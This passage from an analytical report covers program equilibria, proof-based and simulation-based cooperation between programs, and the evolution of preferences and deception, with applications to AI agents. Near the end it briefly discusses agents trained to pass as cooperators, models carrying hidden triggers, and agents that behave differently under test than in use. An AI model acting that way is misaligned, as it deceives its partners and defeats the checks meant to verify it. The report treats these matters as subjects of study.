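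This is a secret handshake in which the whole program is the signal. When such programs make up a share ε of a population of otherwise unconditional defectors, each earns 1 + ε on average, as before. A defector cannot invade by copying the signal, because a program with the same text behaves the same way.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that its cooperation is fragile. Two CliqueBots that encode programs in different ways will defect against each other, although they follow the same rule. In a population split into ten cliques of equal size, each program meets its own kind a tenth of the time and earns 1.1 on average, hardly more than a defector. If the cliques differ in size, members of the largest earn the most and their clique grows, whatever else they are like. An AI system that often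 rewrites itself would also lose its former partners with every edit. A list of approved programs would help, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues instead consider a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

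When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which one occurs. The theorem concerns sentences of the form "if P is provable, then P is true", where P is any statement. If a proof system is reliable, every such sentence is true. Löb showed that a system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove such a sentence only when it can also prove P itself.

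Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument in three steps.

1. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

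Two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if their code differs. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If A is provable, B is true, and if B is provable, A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, both are true, and Löb's theorem again yields a proof of "A and B". Barasz and colleagues note that the versions can use different programming languages and, to some extent, even different proof systems.

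The default action matters. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though this rule seems friendlier. By the same three steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", they prove that they will both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it earns 2 from them when it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The second proof requires the extra assumption that arithmetic is free of contradictions, which cannot be proved within arithmetic itself. The table shows what each program earns in the prisoner's dilemma.

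| Payoff to the program in this column | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a joke about a person with a cold to defend PrudentBot's defection against agents that always cooperate. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it might spread further. It doesn't, but nobody would reward it by infecting their friends. The example works because nobody cares about the virus, and they accept that caring about it would change the payoffs so that the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

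Selection gives another reason to defect against unconditional cooperators. Among FairBots, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. If they make up a share q of the population, a rare defector earns 1 + 3q, which is more than the 2 everyone else earns once q passes a third. Among PrudentBots, unconditional cooperators earn almost nothing, so they die out before they are common enough for defectors to spread.

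No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, though they doubt it would arise naturally. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against an unconditional defector.

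Real programs also cannot search forever. A practical FairBot would check every proof up to some maximum length and defect if none showed that its opponent would cooperate. According to Barasz and colleagues, two such FairBots still cooperate if the maximum is large enough, but the search might take impossibly long. They present their results as showing that this kind of cooperation is possible, and do not claim that it is practical. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended Löb's theorem to agents with limited resources.

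### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do. But if two programs both do only this, each simulates the other simulating it without end, and they never reach a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move.

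Suppose the probability is 5%. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain has 20 levels on average and is certain to end. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above copies the one below it, so both programs always cooperate.

An unconditional defector gets 0.05·4 + 0.95·1 = 1.15 from this program, far less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. But with these payoffs, a partner that defects about 5% of the time gets 2.003, slightly more than if it always cooperated, because an exploiter and its victim together get as much as two cooperators (4 + 0 = 2 + 2). If the exploiter got 3.8 instead of 4, this gain would vanish.

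Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. His program responds to the opponent's simulated move instead of a previous one. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single round, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

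The simulating program can also cooperate with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers such combinations. If FairBot can prove that the simulator will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and then the simulator does too, whether it copies FairBot or stops early. By Löb's theorem again, this is enough to prove that both cooperate. So programs need not split into mutually hostile groups because their designers chose different methods.

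### Why readable code also allows bad outcomes

These methods can also produce bad outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any combination of payoffs that the game allows, provided that each player gets at least its threat point, which is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems and had long known similar ones for repeated games.

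To prove the theorem, Tennenholtz wrote a program that contains a full plan for the game. If everyone submits this program, each player carries out its part of the plan. If one player submits anything else, the others punish it by holding it to its threat point. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that the proof relies on comparing the programs' text, as CliqueBot does.

The threat point in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can get 1 by defecting too. In one possible plan, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time. The first player gets 1.2 and the second 2.8. The first player accepts this because it would get at most 1 with any other program.

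In hawk-dove the threat point is 0, the payoff to a dove that meets a hawk. Suppose the plan tells both players to choose hawk 80% of the time. They fight in 64% of encounters and earn an average of 0.08 each, compared with 2 if both played dove and 2/3 if they couldn't read each other's code. Yet neither can do better by submitting a different program alone, because the other player would then always play hawk, leaving it with at most 0.

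Selection removes some of these bad equilibria. If everyone submits an unconditional defector, no single designer can do better by switching, but a group of FairBots earns 1 + ε on average and spreads. The fighting programs are harder to displace. A mutant that plays dove with its own kind gets at most 0 from the residents, so it earns at most 2ε on average. The residents earn 0.08 from one another and 4 from any mutant that yields to them, so they earn more than the mutants whatever the mutants' share.

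This does not contradict Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's theorem. Their agents have preferences over what happens in the base game, so a mutant that acts like a resident can get the treatment that residents give each other. A program that compares source code can punish a mutant whose code differs, even if the mutant would have behaved identically. Cooperation is therefore more likely to win if programs respond to what others will do rather than to how their code is written.

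When a game has several good outcomes, the programs also have to agree on one. Barasz and colleagues note that versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games would face a coordination or bargaining problem that their theory does not show how to solve.

### Agents that ignore what they see

In the effort game, an altruist or a spiteful agent gains because its partner notices its preferences and responds to them. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton object that earlier models forced partners to respond this way. A partner might do better to commit to a fixed action and ignore everyone's preferences.

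When k = −0.5, for example, spite benefits an agent because a selfish partner responds by reducing its effort. If the partner instead commits to the selfish level of effort, a spiteful agent with α = −0.2 earns 0.1596, less than the 0.16 it would earn by being selfish. Altruism also does worse than selfishness against such a partner, as it does when nobody notices it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let two kinds of agent compete. Some have a preference α and respond optimally to whomever they meet. Others always take one fixed action, which everyone can see in advance. Altruistic or spiteful populations can still persist, as in the earlier models, but so can a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action. Neither kind of population is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because some mutants earn as much as the residents and can accumulate by chance.

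For example, altruists with α = 1/3 each put in an effort of 0.75 when k = 0.5, and each earns 0.4688. A mutant that always puts in 0.75 also earns 0.4688. But the mutant does not reward anyone for being altruistic, and a selfish agent earns 0.4727 against it. Once such mutants make up about half the population, selfish agents can invade.

### What thinking costs

DiGiovanni and colleagues next assume a small penalty for working out a best reply to a partner's preferences instead of always taking the same action. In the last example, the mutant with a fixed effort of 0.75 now earns more than the altruists, however small the penalty, because the two earned the same before and only the altruists are penalized. In a single game, the only evolutionarily stable agent is then one that always plays the selfish equilibrium action.

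The penalty also stops secret handshakers from spreading while they are rare. They have to recognise whom they are facing and choose their action accordingly, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that their penalty is larger than that of agents who simply maximise a utility function. If handshakers make up a share ε of the population and everyone else defects in the prisoner's dilemma, handshakers with a penalty of c earn 1 + ε − c. This beats the defectors' 1 only if ε is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.01, they need more than 1% of the population before they can grow.

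The same calculation applies to a FairBot among unconditional defectors, which spends compute on its search in every encounter but gains only when it meets another program that will cooperate. This obstacle seems less serious for software than for animals, because a biological mutant starts as a single individual, whereas a company can release thousands of copies of an AI agent at once.

### Many games instead of one

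Fixed actions are simple to store for a single game, but an agent that plays many games needs a separate rule for each, while an agent with a general preference can apply it to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize agents for every distinct action they store. An agent with a preference incurs a penalty for only one number, α, plus a small penalty for calculating its best replies.

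They tested this with simulations of two effort games that differ in k. Each simulation had 10 agents and ran for 30 rounds, starting from a random mix of agents with preferences and agents with fixed actions. In each round, an agent usually switched to the strategy that would do best against a randomly chosen member of the population. It switched to a random strategy instead with a probability that began at 1% and fell to zero for the last nine rounds. This process is more like learning from experience than like inheritance.

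When the penalty for each stored action was large enough, agents with preferences took over. When k was close to zero in one game, these agents became more altruistic as k rose in the other game and more spiteful as it fell. When k was between −0.1 and 0.1 in both games, they ended up almost perfectly selfish or, in one case, were replaced by agents with a single fixed action for both games.

The population's behavior depended on the mix of games, but not in proportion to how common each game was. When k was −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, the population became spiteful even if the strongly harmful game made up only about a tenth of encounters, and making that game more common changed little. Likewise, when k was −0.05 in one game and 0.75 in the other, a small share of the strongly helpful game was enough for the population to become altruistic.

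To measure welfare, DiGiovanni and colleagues used k = −0.5 and k = 0.5 and varied how often agents played each game. When storing actions was free, most populations settled on the selfish equilibrium in both games, with close to the lowest total payoff they reached at any cost. A cost of 0.0015 per stored action was always enough for preferences to take over. Whether this made the agents better off depended on the games:

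- When the harmful game made up 10%, 30% or 50% of encounters, the population reached its highest total payoff.
- At 70%, the agents were almost exactly selfish, so their payoff barely changed.
- At 90%, they were spiteful and earned close to the lowest total.

Altruism probably has this advantage because more is at stake in the helpful game, where two selfish agents earn 0.444 each, compared with 0.16 in the harmful game. In each game, the pressure on a very weak preference is proportional to this payoff, so altruism and spite should balance when harmful games make up about 74% of encounters.

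At intermediate costs, the population alternated between selfish agents that respond to others and agents with fixed actions that exploit those responses. The cost needed to stop this alternation was highest when the two games were about equally common, because an agent then gains most from storing a separate action for each game.

In the simulations, the penalty for storing an action had to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for calculating best replies, and it is not obvious that real agents face so large a difference. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this may look unrealistic, but reply that an agent develops the ability to calculate once, while it has to learn a new rule for every situation and recognise when to use it. The simulations also covered only two games. A general-purpose agent might meet thousands, and the penalties for separate rules would add up, whereas one preference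 could still serve for all of them if the games were similar enough.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen when AI agents learn together by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour much as material payoffs shape a population. Developers often penalise complex strategies during training, and some researchers argue that neural networks are biased towards simple solutions anyway. Such agents might therefore learn general altruism or spite instead of a separate habit for each task. If the simulations are a guide, a small share of fiercely competitive tasks could make them spiteful, provided the other tasks gave them little reason to help one another.

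## What if decision procedures are hidden or can be faked?

Altruists, fighters and handshakers gained in the games so far because their partners could tell what they were and treated them differently. An agent with hidden preferences gets the same treatment as everyone else. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied this case, using agents who know how common each type is in the population but learn nothing about the partner they meet. Such a population can be stable only if its members play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, calculated with material payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means everyone defects.

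Ely and Yilankaya had reached a similar result in 2001. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied agents who interact in groups drawn from a larger population. In the working-paper version, self-interest is stable in a large set of environments when preferences are hidden, but plausible kinds of concern for how others are doing can displace it when preferences are visible.

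*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extended the theory to agents with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, drawn from a separate population for each role. There too, only Nash equilibria of the base game can be stable when preferences are hidden.

### Why secrecy favours selfish play

If an agent's partner can't see its disposition, the partner doesn't react to it, so the disposition's only effect is to lower the agent's payoff when it leads the agent to choose something other than its best reply.

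In the effort game with k = 0.5, altruists with α = 1/3 earn 0.4688 with one another. A selfish mutant among them earns 0.4649 if the altruists can see that it is selfish, because they then work less hard. If they can't, they keep working as hard and the mutant earns 0.4727, so selfishness spreads. Spite disappears in the same way. With k = −0.5, spiteful agents earn 0.1563 with one another, while a selfish mutant among them earns 0.1558 if they can see that it is selfish and 0.1567 if they can't. Secrecy therefore lowers the payoff from 0.4688 to 0.4444 in the altruists' case, but raises it slightly, from 0.1563 to 0.16, in the spiteful agents' case.

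Secret contracts fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, two firms earned 100 each until one owner began rewarding the manager partly for revenue. The rival responded by cutting its output from 10 units to 8, which raised the owner's profit to 112. If the rival doesn't know about the contract, it still makes 10 units. The manager then makes 13, the price falls to 17 and the owner's firm earns 13·(17 − 10) = 91.

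A fighter in the hawk-dove game earns 4 from partners who know it will fight. Partners who don't know still play hawk two-thirds of the time, so against them the fighter earns 4·(1/3) − 2/3 = 2/3, the same as everyone else. If fighters become more common, the others play hawk less often, so the population as a whole still plays hawk two-thirds of the time.

When preferences are hidden, selection acts on behaviour, so it can't remove a preference that never changes what an agent does. Alger and Weibull show that, in a large population with random matching, selfish agents do better than any hidden type that behaves differently. But a mutant committed to the better outcome of a coordination game earns exactly as much as selfish agents who already play for that outcome. An AI agent with an unusual goal could likewise survive as long as its goal led to the same actions as material self-interest.

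Hidden preferences can also trap a population in a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, hare hunting is stable when agents can't recognise one another. A secret handshake would undermine that equilibrium by letting stag hunters identify each other and cooperate.

These results assume that agents can't choose whom they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that if they can, one class of preferences that aren't purely selfish keeps its advantage even when hidden. These preferences combine a concern for efficiency with parochialism, a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's group.

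### How often must cooperators spot a defector?

Suppose that cooperators always recognise one another and spot a defector with probability p. They defect against the defectors they spot and cooperate with everyone else. A rare defector gets 4 from a cooperator who doesn't spot it and 1 from one who does, so it earns on average

4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p.

The cooperators earn 2 from one another, so they stay ahead only if p is greater than 2/3. In general, let T be the payoff to a lone defector, R the payoff to each agent when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. Cooperation holds if

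p > (T − R)/(T − P).

The more an agent can gain by cheating, the better detection has to be. For the two charitable funds described earlier, T is 50,000, R is 40,000 and P is 30,000, so cooperators need to spot more than half of all defectors. If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma got 10 instead of 4, they would need to spot more than 8 in 9.

Passing this threshold protects existing cooperation but may not be enough to establish it. A cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 if it spots the defector and 0 if it doesn't, so on average it gets less than the 1 that defectors get from each other. Cooperators therefore spread only once they make up more than an eighth of the population with p = 0.9, or more than a third with p = 0.8.

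Cooperators may also mistake each other for defectors. If each does so with probability f, they earn an average of 2 − f² from one another. An error rate of 10% lowers this average by only 0.01, because with these payoffs, when only one agent defects by mistake, it gains as much as the other loses. But a test that flags cooperators as often as defectors can never protect cooperation, even if it flags 99% of defectors.

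### What partial observation does to stability

The threshold calculation covers only one kind of mutant. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible preference. They assumed that each agent sees its partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is. Neither agent knows whether the other has seen its preferences.

They found that an outcome in which everyone takes the same action without randomising can be stable for p close to 1 only if it is efficient, and for p close to 0 only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Even a strict equilibrium, where any other action would give an agent less, may be unstable when p is small.

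The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Tu and Juang introduce mutants that cooperate when they see that their partner is a fellow mutant and defect otherwise. They do as well as residents against residents. When two mutants meet, both see each other with probability p², and each gets 2. With probability (1 − p)² neither sees the other, and each gets 1. Otherwise, one cooperates while the other defects. With this report's payoffs, the average is

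2p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − p².

Even if p is only 0.1, the mutants earn 1.19 from one another, so they can enter a population of defectors. Mutual defection is therefore stable only when preferences are completely hidden.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) finds that cooperation isn't stable either in games like the prisoner's dilemma, for any p below 1. This seems to be because residents must keep cooperating with partners whose decision procedures they can't see, and a few of those partners may be mutants that sometimes defect. If residents tolerate no risk of defection, cooperation collapses when such mutants arrive. If they tolerate a small risk, a mutant can defect just rarely enough to stay within it. Residents will then cooperate even when they recognise the mutant, so the mutant earns slightly more than 2.

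This is consistent with the two-thirds threshold because the two results assume different agents. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, agents care only about which actions the two players take. The threshold applies to agents who can object to a partner's type, and so will punish a known defector no matter how rarely it defects. A program that compares source code can do this.

Partial observation causes less trouble in the stag hunt. Tu and Juang prove that in a two-player game, a strict equilibrium is stable at every p if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Both players hunting stag meets this condition. Whether mutants can get a population of hare hunters to switch depends on p. Suppose each mutant hunts stag only when it recognises its partner as another mutant. A mutant who recognises its partner without being recognised hunts stag alone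 and gets nothing. On average, mutants earn 1 − p + 3p² from one another, which is more than the hare hunters' 1 only if p is above 1/3.

With fixed roles, even a small chance of not recognising a partner can preserve a worse outcome. In one of Tu and Juang's examples, two agents can coordinate on an outcome that gives both 5 or on one that gives the first agent 5 and the second 10. If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing. The 5-5 outcome is unstable when preferences are perfectly visible, but it can be stable if the probability p of observing them is anything below 1. Agents in the first role gain nothing by switching to the 5-10 outcome, so they aren't compensated for the times when coordination fails.

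The reliability of agents' information matters more here than how often they receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if signals about preferences are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often the signals arrive. For example, if handshakers in the prisoner's dilemma mistake 1% of residents for their own kind, they cooperate with those residents and get 0 instead of 1. They then average 0.99 against residents, so they fall behind while they are rare. They would avoid this loss if the signal were never wrong, even if it seldom arrived.

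### When the ability to deceive evolves

If agents profit from being misread, selection should favour the ability to mislead others and the ability to avoid being misled. Heller and Mohlin therefore let these abilities evolve together with preferences. Each agent has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels bring a larger deduction from its material payoff. The deduction reflects the energy that biological brains use and the time that practising deception takes away from learning other skills.

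When two agents meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. If it succeeds, it knows its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do. The victim then chooses the action it most prefers given this false belief. If the deception fails, or if the agents are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

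A deceiver in this model knows whether its deception has worked, which makes it more dangerous than an agent that always defects. Suppose cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma detect 95% of attempts to deceive them. An agent that always defects earns 0.05·4 + 0.95·1 = 1.15. A deceiver can defect when its deception works and cooperate when it fails, so it earns 0.05·4 + 0.95·2 = 2.1, minus the payoff it gives up to be able to deceive. If it gives up less than 0.1, it earns more than the cooperators, and a high detection rate alone won't keep deceivers out of the population.

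Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the cost of the ability to deceive divided by its probability of success against the least sophisticated agents, at whichever level of ability makes this ratio lowest. For example, a cost of 0.1 and a success rate of 5% give an effective cost of 2. An efficient outcome in which everyone acts alike can be stable if no agent could gain more than the effective cost by deviating, and is unstable otherwise. This result assumes that agents have some action, such as defection, that holds a partner below the efficient payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 4 − 2 = 2, so cooperation can be stable only if the effective cost is at least 2.

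In such a stable population, nobody can deceive. Everyone takes the same action, so sophistication brings no benefit and selection removes it. The fitness penalty for deception still determines whether deceivers could enter.

Heller and Mohlin prove that, except in games with special coincidences among their payoffs, only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception is. This is because the most sophisticated agents can't deceive one another, so a mutant at their level can use the secret handshake with its own kind. Their result depends on equally sophisticated agents seeing each other's preferences, an assumption they call critical. When deception is too easy for cooperation to survive, a prisoner's dilemma may have no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population then cycles between naive cooperation and periods when agents of different levels of sophistication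 coexist and do worse.

Some games allow honest and deceptive agents to coexist permanently. Suppose that a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and that agents must give up 1 point to have an ability that always deceives less sophisticated opponents. If 10% of agents lack the ability, they tie with one another and lose to the other 90%, so they average −0.9. The deceivers beat the honest 10% and tie with one another, so they also average 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Heller and Mohlin show that such a population can be stable if agents would have to give up enough points to reach the next level of sophistication. Everyone would average 0 if nobody had the ability, so the points given up for it are wasted.

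Deceivers can also coexist with honest agents in a hawk-dove game. Heller and Mohlin consider agents who want to play dove with their own type and hawk with everyone else. When two types meet, the more sophisticated agent tricks the other into playing dove. Suppose two doves get 2 each, a hawk gets 5 from a dove and leaves it with 0, and the ability to deceive reduces an agent's payoff by 2.5. If half the population are deceivers, they average (2 + 5)/2 − 2.5 = 1, and the honest agents average (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If deceivers become more common, they average less than honest agents, so the population returns to this mix, provided that greater sophistication would reduce payoffs too much to be worthwhile. Both groups average half of what honest agents would get on their own. The mix is strictly stable only if a hawk's gain from exploiting a dove, here 3, exceeds the dove's loss, here 2.

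Agents who respond to a partner's type can sustain many other outcomes, much like programs that read each other's code. If deceiving others lowers an agent's payoff enough, almost any outcome that gives agents more than they could get while being punished can be stable. If it lowers the payoff only slightly, an outcome where everyone takes the same action can be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. These agents may also all give up some payoff to be hard to deceive. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 more than mutual defection, each could give up almost 1 for this protection and the population could still be stable.

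Heller and Mohlin give deceivers great power, since victims never learn to distrust a convincing story. They expect weaker deception to leave their stable outcomes intact. They also assume that agents are as good at detecting deception as they are at deceiving. AI developers could train these abilities separately, so this assumption may fit software less well than people.

### What AI agents could show each other

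Deception could be cheap for AI agents because a developer pays to create the ability once and can then run many copies. Suppose a firm spends $1 million training a negotiating agent to pass as a cooperator and uses it in 10 million deals. The training costs 10 cents per deal. If the agent fools 5% of partners, each successful deception costs $2, so cooperation is safe only in deals where cheating would gain less than $2. Verification that cut the success rate to 0.1% would raise the cost per success to $100.

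Source code can be enough to prove how a short program such as FairBot will behave. A language model's code mostly describes how to combine an input with billions of learned numbers, called weights, and reveals little about the model's choices. Someone who also has the weights can run the model and see how it responds. But nobody can try every input, and a developer can train a model to act differently when a particular trigger appears, so publishing the weights doesn't make behaviour predictable. A partner would also need to know the model's instructions, what it has stored in memory and which tools it can use.

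Publishing a model's weights weakens its bargaining position, because an opponent with a copy can rehearse the negotiation thousands of times and find the lowest offer the model accepts. An agent may therefore want to prove something about itself without revealing everything.

Two agents can check that they have the same weights without revealing them by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. As with CliqueBot, even a harmless update to one agent breaks the match, because it changes that agent's fingerprint. Anyone can copy a fingerprint, so receiving the right one does not prove that the matching model is running.

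Remote attestation is meant to supply this proof. A special chip calculates a fingerprint of the program loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A partner who checks the signature learns which program the chip loaded, if the chip is secure and its manufacturer is honest. Cryptographic proofs can instead show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a special chip. They usually take far more computation than running the model.

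Both methods establish a program's identity, which is enough for agents that cooperate only with approved programs. But an exploitative program can prove its identity as easily as a cooperative one. The owner of an approved agent might also run another agent that breaks the agreement on its behalf. If the approved agent can rewrite itself, partners need new proof after each change.

An agent's past behaviour is evidence of what it does, whatever its code looks like. An agent that defected at random in 3% of its encounters would have only about a 5% chance of completing 100 without defecting, so a clean record of that length is fairly good evidence that it defects less often. But an exploiter could choose when to defect, behaving well in 100 small deals and cheating in the first large one. Agents can also behave differently in tests than in use. Attestation makes a record more useful by showing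 that the program that earned it is the one now acting, but it doesn't show that the program will act the same way when more is at stake.

Agents can sometimes avoid the problem by binding their actions instead of revealing how they decide. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma leaves a deposit worth 3 with a short program that both can read. The program returns a cooperator's deposit and gives a defector's deposit to the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 4 − 3 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 + 3 = 3, while defecting yields 1, because each defector loses its own deposit and receives the other's. Cooperating therefore gives each player a higher material payoff whatever the other does, even if neither can see the other's preferences. This works only if the program can check what each player did, which is easier for a payment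 or a delivery than for a promise to negotiate in good faith.

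## Does it matter whom an agent meets?

In models where agents meet at random, selection favours selfish play when preferences are hidden. But AI agents often don't meet at random. A company that runs thousands of copies of one negotiating agent may find two of them on opposite sides of a deal, and agents on one platform may deal mostly with each other. An agent that meets its own type more often than it would by chance is more likely to be treated the way it treats others, even if it can't tell whom it is facing.

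### Cooperators that meet cooperators

Assortativity, written s, is the chance that an agent of a given type meets another of that type, minus the chance that an agent of a different type meets one. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when they meet only their own type. When mutants are rare, a mutant meets another mutant with probability s and a resident otherwise, while residents almost always meet residents.

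Suppose agents in a prisoner's dilemma meet their own type with probability s and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 2 from another cooperator and nothing from a defector, so it averages 2s. The defectors earn 1, so cooperators spread if s is above 1/2. A rare defector among cooperators earns 1 from another defector and 4 from a cooperator, so it averages s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s. This beats the cooperators' 2 if s is below 2/3. When s is between 1/2 and 2/3, each type can invade the other, and both survive. At s = 0.6, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Cooperators then meet a cooperator 80% of the time, defectors do so 20% of the time, and both earn 1.6.

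A large market share does not by itself create assortativity. If one model runs 90% of all agents and agents meet at random, its copies meet each other 90% of the time, but a rival's agents meet those copies just as often. So s is still 0, and a defecting rival can exploit the copies no less easily than if their share were small.

### What a hidden type would come to want

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences are stable when nobody can see anyone else's and s can be positive. Their answer is an agent that maximises

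(1 − s)·w(x, y) + s·w(x, x),

where x is its own action and y its partner's. The first part is its actual payoff. The second is what it would get if its partner acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only in ways one could want everyone to act. They call an agent that mixes these two aims *homo moralis*. With s = 0 it is selfish, and with s = 1 it considers only what would happen if everyone did the same.

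The formula also gives what a rare mutant earns if it does x while the residents do y, so residents with these preferences already do whatever would be best for a mutant. If there is only one best choice, a mutant that behaves differently earns less and cannot invade. Conversely, if every kind of mutant can arise, some mutant can invade a population that settles on another way of acting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, such agents start to cooperate at a lower s than the pure cooperators above, because they can cooperate some of the time. Among defectors, one act of cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, from 1 to 4. This is worthwhile once s passes 1/3. When the partner cooperates too, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 2, so the agents don't always cooperate. They cooperate with probability (3s − 1)/(1 + s), which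 is one-third at s = 0.5. In hawk-dove, the same value of s cuts the stable share of hawk play from two-thirds to two-ninths and raises the average payoff from 0.67 to 1.85.

In the effort game, these agents choose the same effort as altruists who give their partner's payoff a weight of α = s, whether one agent's effort helps or harms the other. With s = 0.25, each agent earns 0.463 instead of 0.444 when k = 0.5, and 0.163 instead of 0.160 when k = −0.5. But when agents could see one another's preferences, the version of the game in which effort harms the other agent led to spite.

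Assortativity can come from kinship, since a sibling has a one-half chance of sharing a rare trait inherited from one parent. It can also come from how new habits spread. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with 100 students per class, where a change in teaching alters the ethics of 40 students in one class. If half of all graduates go into business with a classmate, an altered student's partner is also altered with probability ½ × 39/99, or about 0.2. An update that reaches 40 of the 100 agents on one platform would have the same effect if half of those agents' deals were with others on the platform.

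If agents can see which group a partner belongs to, the stable preference depends on the group. In this example, 39 of an altered student's 99 classmates are also altered, so the stable moral weight would be about 0.39 towards classmates and zero towards everyone else. The stable weight also varies between activities, so one agent could be considerate in one market and selfish in another.

Agents may also be able to see a partner's type, and not just its group. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, studied agents that, like secret handshakers, can recognise their own type and adjust their preferences accordingly. These agents evolve to be fully Kantian towards their own type, however low the assortativity. Towards other types, they apply the weight that would be stable if everyone met at random and could see one another's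 preferences.

### When acting alike is the wrong test

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same can give poor answers when partners ought to do different things. At the narrow bridge described earlier, a fully Kantian agent tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, because that is the best rule if everyone follows it. Suppose it visits a place where everyone always crosses. A selfish visitor would wait, and would get 2 while the other agent got 4. The Kantian visitor still tosses its coin. Both agents get nothing when it crosses, so on average it gets 1 and the other agent gets 2. Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with an example of this form, and accept that their moral agent can be less kind than a selfish one.

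Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, show that this weakness can make the moral type unstable. In one of their games, only the higher of two efforts counts. Each agent gets four times the higher effort, minus the square of its own. With s = 0.5, the moral agents choose efforts spread evenly from 1 to 2 and earn 4.33 on average. Mutants that choose 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability earn 4.75. They do better because one partner often works hard while the other does little. A moral agent overlooks this because it judges each level of effort as if its partner would choose the same level.

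Ordinary altruists with α = 0.5 don't make this mistake. They spread their efforts between 0 and 3 and earn 5. Akdeniz and colleagues conclude that if agents can randomise in this way, any stable preference will produce the same behaviour as altruism with a weight of s. They also found that Alger and Weibull's proof doesn't rule out certain mutants that randomise between two nearby efforts. They consider this a minor fault and repair it by excluding such mutants.

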